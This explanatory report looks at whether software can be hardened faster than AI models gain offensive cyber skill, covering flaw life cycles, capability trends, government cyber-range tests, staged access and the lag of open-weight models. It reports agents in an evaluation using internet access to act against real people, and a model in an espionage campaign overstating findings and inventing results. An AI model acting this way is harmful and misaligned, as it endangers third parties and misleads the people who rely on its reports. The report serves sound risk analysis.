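# Can software be hardened faster than AI learns to attack it?

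## How software flaws are found, exploited and fixed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Nearly every large program contains some. Attackers search for flaws so they can steal data or shut systems down for ransom, and defenders search for the same flaws so they can repair them first. Both searches used to depend on a few experts. AI systems now do much of the work for both sides, and many more flaws are being disclosed. The 2026 count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

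The steps between a programmer's mistake and a repaired computer are much older than the AI tools. The security technologist Bruce Schneier divided them into five phases in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2000). *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) proposed a similar life cycle and tested it against break-in reports held by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that helps researchers and software makers deal with flaws. Both accounts still apply, and an invented example makes them easier to follow.

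### The life of one flaw

In 2015 a programmer at a software company writes a document server, a program that lets an organisation's staff share files over a network. One routine copies the name of each uploaded file into a stretch of memory with room for 256 characters. The programmer forgets to make the routine check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites adjacent memory. This kind of mistake, called a buffer overflow, can in bad cases let an outsider run commands on the machine with the program's privileges. The company ships the server, and thousands of organisations install it.

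For eleven years nobody notices the overflow, because ordinary file names are too short to trigger it. During that time it does no harm and belongs to the latent pool, meaning the vulnerabilities in software that nobody has yet found. Nobody knows how big this pool is, and its size matters. Defenders could nearly empty a small pool, but if it is very large, most of the flaws they remove will be different from the ones attackers later find. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument by Brady and colleagues that testing large systems soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. AI tools may have moved that point a long way.

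Suppose that on 2 March 2026 a researcher finds the overflow with an AI tool before any attacker does, and reports it privately to the company. An engineer there has to reproduce the problem and rank it against the other reports in the queue. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists this stage as validation and prioritisation. The engineer confirms the flaw on 9 March. Writing a fix and testing that it breaks nothing else takes until 10 April. Meanwhile the researcher keeps the flaw secret under an embargo, but a second person could find it independently or hear about it from someone who knows. Schneier thought this phase could be an enormous risk or no risk at all, depending on who knows about the flaw.

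On 14 April the company releases the fix as an update and publishes a notice with a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and people also call a single entry "a CVE". Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), flaws that a developer could fix independently of each other should get separate numbers, while several products that share the same faulty code share one number. Totals like the one above therefore count a bug in an obscure program the same as one in a component that much of the industry uses.

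The overflow is now a known flaw (also called an "N-day"). It is public and has a fix that many systems have not yet installed. Defenders can now learn what to install, but attackers can also learn where to look, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what the company changed. Google's threat researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to scan fixes in this way (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). On 19 April a criminal group breaks into its first victim with a working exploit, which is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. According to the research organisation RAND, an exploit may let an intruder reach other parts of the system, run code there or act as its administrator.

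An exploit does more harm once somebody packages it as a ready-made tool, because an attack then takes hardly any skill. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh saw this happen with phf, a small program that came with two popular web servers of the 1990s. Details of its flaw and a correction were public in February 1996. A script for attacking it appeared in June, and reported intrusions climbed steeply in August and continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the correction. The records include only the intrusions that victims chose to report.

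In the invented case, a bank installs the update on 16 April and a hospital installs it on 14 June. A clinic never installs it, because nobody there remembers that the server is running. The hospital was not necessarily negligent. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists reasons why an organisation may have to wait. It may need to test the update, be able to restart the machine only in a scheduled outage, or have to change other software that connects to the server. After installation, someone should verify that the update took effect and keep checking, because restoring a machine from a backup can bring back the old version.

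Remediation is all the work from confirming the flaw to having the fix running on the affected systems. (CERT/CC uses the word more narrowly, for developing and testing the fix.) Some software doesn't require all of this work. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out that when a company runs the program on its own machines and customers only connect to it, the company can deploy the fix as soon as it is ready, without any action by customers and sometimes without public notice.

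### If the attackers find it first

Suppose instead that an attacker finds the overflow in November 2025 and uses it from 1 December, while the company suspects nothing. The overflow is then a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers first use it. Definitions differ a little. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) defines a zero-day attack as exploitation before public disclosure, while Greig's definition depends on whether the software's maker knew of the flaw. The attack of 1 December fits all three definitions. If the company had announced the flaw before it had a fix, and the first attack had come in between, the definitions would classify it differently. Counts of zero-days can therefore differ depending on the definition used.

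A careful attacker can keep a zero-day secret for a long time. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers, covering 2008 to 2011, to see when malicious files first appeared. They found that another piece of malware had already used one of the flaws behind Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, for more than two years before the flaw was disclosed in July 2010. Most of the zero-days they identified hit few machines, but after disclosure the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This suggests that a flaw mainly endangers selected targets while it is secret, and everyone who has not updated once it is public. The data are old and cover only one antivirus company's customers, but attackers still copy exploits that they know work, which is what drove the increase.

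Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. For the invented flaw, it is five days if the researcher finds it first and minus 134 days if the attacker does. Some analysts count from the release of the fix instead, as Google's security firm Mandiant did in a study described in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Both versions rely on the first known attack, but victims often do not publish the date of a first attack, and Google Cloud warns that earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. The true figure can therefore be lower than the recorded one but never higher.

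The exposure window for a flaw on a given system is the time during which attackers can use the flaw and the fix is not installed. If the criminals get their exploit on 19 April, the bank has no exposure window, the hospital's lasts 56 days, and the clinic's is still open. If attackers have had the flaw since 1 December, the bank is exposed for 136 days, even though it updated within two days of the release. Schneier's original "window of exposure" was broader because it started as soon as the flaw existed. He also considered the level of risk during the window, since ten days in which one spy agency has the exploit pose a different risk from ten days in which every petty criminal has it.

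### Ways to harden software

Hardening means making software or networks harder to attack. The everyday form is patching, or installing the update, which removes one flaw. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh call a system hardened when it has every available security correction, and vulnerable as soon as one is missing. By that standard, the hospital's server went from hardened to vulnerable on 14 April, although nobody had changed it. The standard also leaves out the latent pool, so a server that counts as hardened can still have many flaws that nobody has reported.

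Rewriting the software in a memory-safe language goes further, because such a language rules out a large class of flaws in how programs use memory. The overlong file name would cause an error message or a crash instead of letting an attacker in, and the same would hold for every other overflow in the rewritten code, including those that nobody has found. In March 1997 a researcher disclosed a buffer overflow, together with a fix, in the login code of a mail server distributed by the University of Washington. In July 1998 another buffer overflow came to light in a different part of the server's authentication code, and attackers had a script for it within days. The 1997 patch did not fix the second flaw, but a memory-safe rewrite would have prevented both. It would not have helped with phf, whose programmers had failed to filter one special character out of what users typed, a mistake that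 is possible in any language.

Formal verification can also cover mistakes of that sort. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. If the specification for the document server includes "no request from outside ever causes a write beyond the reserved memory", a proof establishes this for all possible file names, while a test checks only the names somebody tried. The proof covers only what is in the specification. If the rule that users may read only their own department's files is missing, a verified server may still let them read other departments' files.

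Isolating a system makes a flaw harder to reach but doesn't remove it. The hospital could put its document server behind a firewall, or move it to a separate part of the network, on the day of the notice rather than in June. Isolation also works against flaws nobody knows about. Schneier put his hopes in detection and response for a similar reason, since an alarm can catch an intruder whichever flaw the intruder used. But the barrier around an isolated system can fail, and people who need the server still need a way through.

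The last option is to retire the software by uninstalling it, switching off the vulnerable feature, or decommissioning the machine. For the clinic this is clearly the right choice, and it would remove every flaw in the server, known or not, but someone has to know that the server exists. Elsewhere, retiring software means losing whatever it was doing, which may be too great a loss for a program that runs a hospital's scanners.

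### A comparison of rates

Whether defenders can harden software faster than AI learns to attack it depends on the speed of both attack and defense. The speed of attack depends on how quickly AI's offensive skill grows, how quickly that skill spreads to people who want to misuse it, and how long they need to turn a flaw into an attack. The speed of defense depends on how quickly defenders find flaws, how many they can remediate in a given time (their remediation throughput), and how quickly they rewrite, verify, isolate or retire software that patching cannot make secure.

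The outcome depends on more than which side has the better AI, as the invented flaw shows. The hospital installed the fix 104 days after the researcher discovered the flaw. Writing and testing the fix took 32 of those days, and the hospital's own delay took 61. If the company had an AI that produced a reliable fix in one day, the update would come out 31 days earlier, on 14 March. Criminals who learned of the flaw from the update would have their exploit five days later, on 19 March, and if the hospital still took 61 days, it would install the fix on 14 May. Its exposure window would still be 56 days. The faster fix would shorten the window only if attackers already knew of the flaw or might have found it during the embargo.

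If the criminals get the better AI instead, and need one day rather than five, the hospital's window of exposure grows from 56 days to 60, which hardly changes its position. The bank, which was not exposed before, is now exposed for one day. Faster attackers therefore make the most difference to organisations that used to be fast enough, since the slow ones were already exposed.

Similarly, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose researchers confirm 1,000 flaws a month in some collection of programs and the maintainers can fix 200. The backlog grows by 800 a month. If AI doubles the discoveries, it grows by 1,800. The flaws were already there, so finding them doesn't make the software worse, but an attacker with a similar tool can find them too. Many people in the field therefore suspect that repair, more than discovery, is the bottleneck.

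Attackers don't need the best AI. They can get into a clinic through a two-year-old flaw with a public exploit if the clinic hasn't installed the fix. They need only one weak point, while a defender has to cover all of them, and they can use the same exploit against many victims. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they do. Defenders have advantages too. They usually have the source code, they can share what they find, and a fix, once installed, stops every attacker from using that flaw, however skilled they are.

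Schneier returned to the question in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay for the trade publication CSO. He expects AI to favour the defender in new software, where a tool can find and repair flaws before release. He is less sure about existing software. He doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching requires more testing and a wider understanding of the program. He also leaves open how quickly reliable updates will arrive and how quickly customers will install them. Much older software, especially in devices, has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched. If AI strengthens attackers before defenders have dealt with this older software, society will face a window of vulnerability, a period in which attackers have strong AI and most software is not yet hardened against it.

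## How fast AI's offensive skill is growing

How soon such a window might open depends first on how quickly AI models are getting better at attacking. Researchers usually track this with the cyber time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80% reliability succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take an expert an hour. The hour measures the task's difficulty, and the model may need more time or much less.

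### How researchers measure a time horizon

The research non-profit METR developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, borrowed it for hacking. Testers start with tasks of very different lengths. They time experts on these tasks, or ask experts to estimate the time, and then run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the testers can fit a falling curve through the results. A common choice is the logistic curve:

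P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert takes, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of an hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so horizons at different reliability levels are not comparable.

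The testers repeat this for the best models from each period and fit an exponential trend. If the horizon is H now and doubles every D months, it will be H × 2^(m/D) after m months.

Peters used five existing benchmarks, with tasks that take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. In July 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert six minutes. The horizon was doubling about every five months. This was a rough first estimate. Peters later pointed out in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted guesses, and that all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, where players attack a prepared target to find a hidden piece of text. These competitions leave out much of what real attackers do.

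### Estimates of the doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of tasks and has timed experts on more than a third of them. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut this estimate to 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were far above either trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, leaves open whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

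Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. The two newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of just over three hours, and *Import AI 452* notes that both lay above the fitted trends. For software engineering, AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Most of the groups' estimates for recent years fall between four and six months despite their different tasks and success rates, which makes the estimates somewhat more credible.

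The horizons themselves are less reliable, because they depend on how much computing the testers allow. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task. When the firm gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, though some of the gain may come simply from the second try.

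AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Attackers have no reason to keep to that limit, and AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

### How a forecast from the trend would have done

AISI's own example shows how badly an extrapolation can miss. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Someone forecasting a year ahead from there would have got one of these answers:

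- With a doubling time of 8 months, 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes.
- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes.

By May 2026, only eight months into that twelve-month period, Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt, within the token cap. Each task takes an expert at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the cap. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take 23 months at the faster rate and 39 months at the slower one.

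Six tasks are too few to establish that either model has an eight-hour horizon. AISI has only a few human timings for these tasks, and other long tasks might have been harder for the models. Sonnet 4.5 is also only one model and may not lie exactly on the trend. But only a very large error would bring the result back down to 94 minutes.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The time-horizon comparison suggests a larger jump, since Mythos Preview came more than a year before the 4.7-month trend would have reached eight hours. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch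 AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws.

A trend like this is a poor guide to what models will be able to do on a particular date. A defender who had prepared for the forecast 94 minutes would have underestimated the models by a factor of five or more, with months of the forecast year still to go. AISI's estimates have also moved only towards faster growth since November 2025. Growth could still slow down, but given this record it seems sensible to allow more room for growth that is faster than forecast than for growth that is slower. AISI's tasks will not help much with the next forecast, because they are too short to show how long a task must be before the newest models begin to fail.

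### Attacks on practice networks

Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks, but a real intrusion involves many different steps in sequence. AISI tests whether AI can complete such sequences on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practising attacks.

In the range "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about twenty hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI built an attack route into each range for the models to find, and nobody defends either network.

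The models released up to February 2026 got only partway through the attack scenarios. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven of them and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 soon followed with 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. By May AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, until then unsolved, in 3 of 10.

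These rates are rough because each model had only ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. The first completions are much less likely to be luck, since no earlier model had finished either range even once. The later version of Mythos Preview also shows that skill can grow between releases, without a new model name to alert defenders.

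AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The simulated company keeps its office, management and research systems separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt internal traffic and run software that looks for malicious activity. This time, AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. A model starts without an account and has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

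AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy went from unsolved to fully solved between one model and the next, so the success rate no longer shows how much more the newest models can do.

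AISI also noticed that, unlike earlier models, these models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

The result has several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the test. One of Windows' own protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. When GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the machines in November, they lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A real network may be harder to attack for these reasons, but it may also be easier because it has old systems and careless habits that Zero Energy lacked.

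A set-up error matters more. AISI meant the models to start outside the company and break in through its outward-facing machines, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them pass off their connections as internal and reach protected systems without that first break-in. Zero Energy therefore became what the security industry calls a test of assumed compromise, in which the attacker starts inside. The results are still quite informative about the risk, since real intruders often get inside with a stolen password, but they do not show that the models could have broken in from outside.

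The test's most important gap is probably that the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to be active in a monitored network. A team might have shut the models out halfway or noticed nothing, and the test cannot show which. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that evaluations now need active defenders because models have become too capable for the simpler settings. They add that such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

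AISI had another reason to redesign its tests. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work. Measurement may slow as models get stronger, which is a problem because the models change every few months.

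Tests by the security firm Irregular also show a steep rise. Its CyScenarioBench scores models on carrying out attacks from start to finish. In Epoch AI's collection of results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Mythos Preview 29%, and its successor Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 37%. GPT-6 Astra reached 59% in September, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In FrontierCyber, a harder Irregular test, models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

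In November 2026, OpenAI rated the cyber capability of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical". A model meets that standard if it can, without human help, either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI said that its results support the rating for both Astra models. The two kinds of test relate to different conditions. Zero Energy mainly bears on the second, while Irregular's Elite challenges, which GPT-6 Astra could not yet do in September, are closer to the first.

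### What governments forecast

The NCSC gives each likelihood term in its forecasts a fixed probability range, which makes its older forecasts easier to check than most. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It also judged it highly likely that only groups with good training data, among other things, would be able to use AI in more sophisticated ways. The second judgement was wrong about what would hold other groups back. The attackers in the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 didn't need training data because they used Anthropic's commercial model.

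The NCSC published its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It judged that threats would almost certainly become more frequent and more intense, and that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely in that period and said, without giving a probability, that skilled people would need to stay involved.

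This looked right for a while. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that in the 2025 espionage campaign, people still had to check the model's work because it overstated its findings and invented results. By late 2026 it looked much weaker. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a swarm of autonomous agents carried out an intrusion from beginning to end over several days. One such case does not refute a forecast of 25–35%, and experts could disagree about whether it counts as advanced. There is stronger evidence against the statement that skilled people would have to remain involved, since both Astra models took over Zero Energy without any human help.

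The NCSC also expected that in the near term only highly capable states would benefit fully from AI in advanced operations. A median cost of $168 suggests that money will not keep others out. Restricted access to the best models still does, but only temporarily. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC's 2025 assessment did warn, though, that technical surprise was likely.

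On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes as a rare step. According to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, the agencies said the most advanced models could overcome prevailing cybersecurity know-how within months. They were about right in the laboratory, since the Zero Energy results, which AISI published a little over five months later, showed models beating a network that followed many recommended practices. The agencies also said AI was likely to raise the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, but that depends on what attackers do with the models.

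In the newest British forecast, the NCSC judges that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This is a modest forecast of skill, because these attacks need no zero-days. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) adds that the NCSC considers China probably the best equipped to carry out AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure. The headline sounds more certain than the forecast about old technology, in which "likely" leaves at least a one-in-four chance that such attacks will not happen on that scale by 2028.

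The NCSC gave this warning on 3 November 2026, a week before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. After the results came out, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that their calculation of risk had changed.

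## How long defenders' head start lasts

A highly skilled model gives attackers little help while only its developer and a few trusted defenders can use it. The length of this head start matters about as much as the model's skill, and a widely held argument about the next few years depends on it.

### The argument for a window of vulnerability

The argument has three premises and draws two conclusions from them:

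1. AI makes a large stock of old flaws findable, including some that people and automated tests had missed for decades.
2. Attackers get the same ability within months.
3. Fixing the flaws and installing the fixes takes longer than that.
4. So there will be a dangerous period in which attackers can find and use flaws that are still open on many systems.
5. The period ends once defenders have drained the stock or replaced the software that contained it.

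How many flaws AI can find depends on how many remain undiscovered and how quickly AI gets better at finding them. How soon attackers catch up depends on how far the best model they can use without restrictions lags behind the best restricted one. How long repairs take depends on how fast developers can fix flaws and how quickly organisations install the updates. The hopeful outcome also assumes that defenders remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

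Anthropic made a similar argument on 7 April 2026, when it announced a programme to give selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage.

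The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP share the near-term worry. They wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), expects the steep rise in disclosed flaws to level off, but only after a long time. AISI claims only that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, and does not predict that they will finish the work.

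Anthropic sells the models it warns about, so some scepticism is reasonable. Epoch AI reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right about GPT-5.5, defenders' head start was more fragile than Anthropic's announcement suggested, because OpenAI released that model to the public in the same month. From then on, only GPT-5.5's safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing a similar level of skill.

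### Who gets the strongest models first

Under staged access, a developer gives a model to trusted defenders first, and to everyone else later or in a more limited form. OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It later expanded the programme to offer approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

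Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview and planned no general release. It gave access through Project Glasswing, which started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

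On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 blocks dual-use cyber work, which would help an attacker as much as a defender. Three days later the White House banned foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). According to Baran, organisations in critical sectors got Mythos 5 back first, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide at the end of the month. Some defenders lost more than two weeks of their head start because of the ban, which did not slow the developers of open-weight models.

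Anthropic next widened access on 21 August, when it began letting customers on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. OpenAI launched two tiers the same month, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and The Stack noted that only Red members could "go on offense". Anthropic introduced three tiers of its own on 6 October. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's current Daybreak overview.

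| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
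| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals, but not on the Astra models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, specialised cyber models |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use one. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

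Many defenders still lack the access or staff they need. Members of Daybreak Blue get the normal refusals when they use OpenAI's strongest general models. A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to use its access for clients, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to a member's internal work. Anthropic gave American state and local governments credits for its public models, in a programme that StateScoop describes as separate from Glasswing. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers to subsidise the cost, but organisations without security staff have nobody to apply or to act on the results.

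In June Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members. The programme also helps non-members, because a repair to a web browser or Linux protects everyone who installs it. It does nothing, however, for software that a non-member organisation wrote for its own use.

### How far open-weight models lag

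Developers cannot vet the users of open-weight models, so defenders' head start lasts at most until these models catch up with closed ones.

AISI measures the lag by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested the models on 70 security tasks. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required a specialist with ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

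GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier in February. On the practice network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has few practice networks. It also made little effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

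The July estimate had a more serious limitation. Both closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that followed. At first they did not. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It failed to produce an exploit of the most serious kind for any of them, while the leading models did so for 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts, just over three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. An open model can thus do something occasionally long before it can do it reliably, and an attacker who can make many attempts may not need reliability.

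In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, as measured by Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that open models' lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, so they seem to be further behind in security than in other work.

The latest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new practice networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones and concluded that the lag had broadly held. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service four and a half months later, on 23 October, and published the weights in November. So an open model repeated the jump, and at least one company took less than the 6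 to 12 months Anthropic had predicted in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

For most defenders the head start was much shorter than four and a half months, because it began only when they got access. Enterprise customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 for 63 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. Individuals who applied for Defense Access on its first day had at most 17 days.

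Closed models have improved in the meantime. By September, testers had access to GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that took over Zero Energy. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027. Each new generation of models gives defenders a new head start, but attackers' tools also become more capable each time.

### What could change the lag

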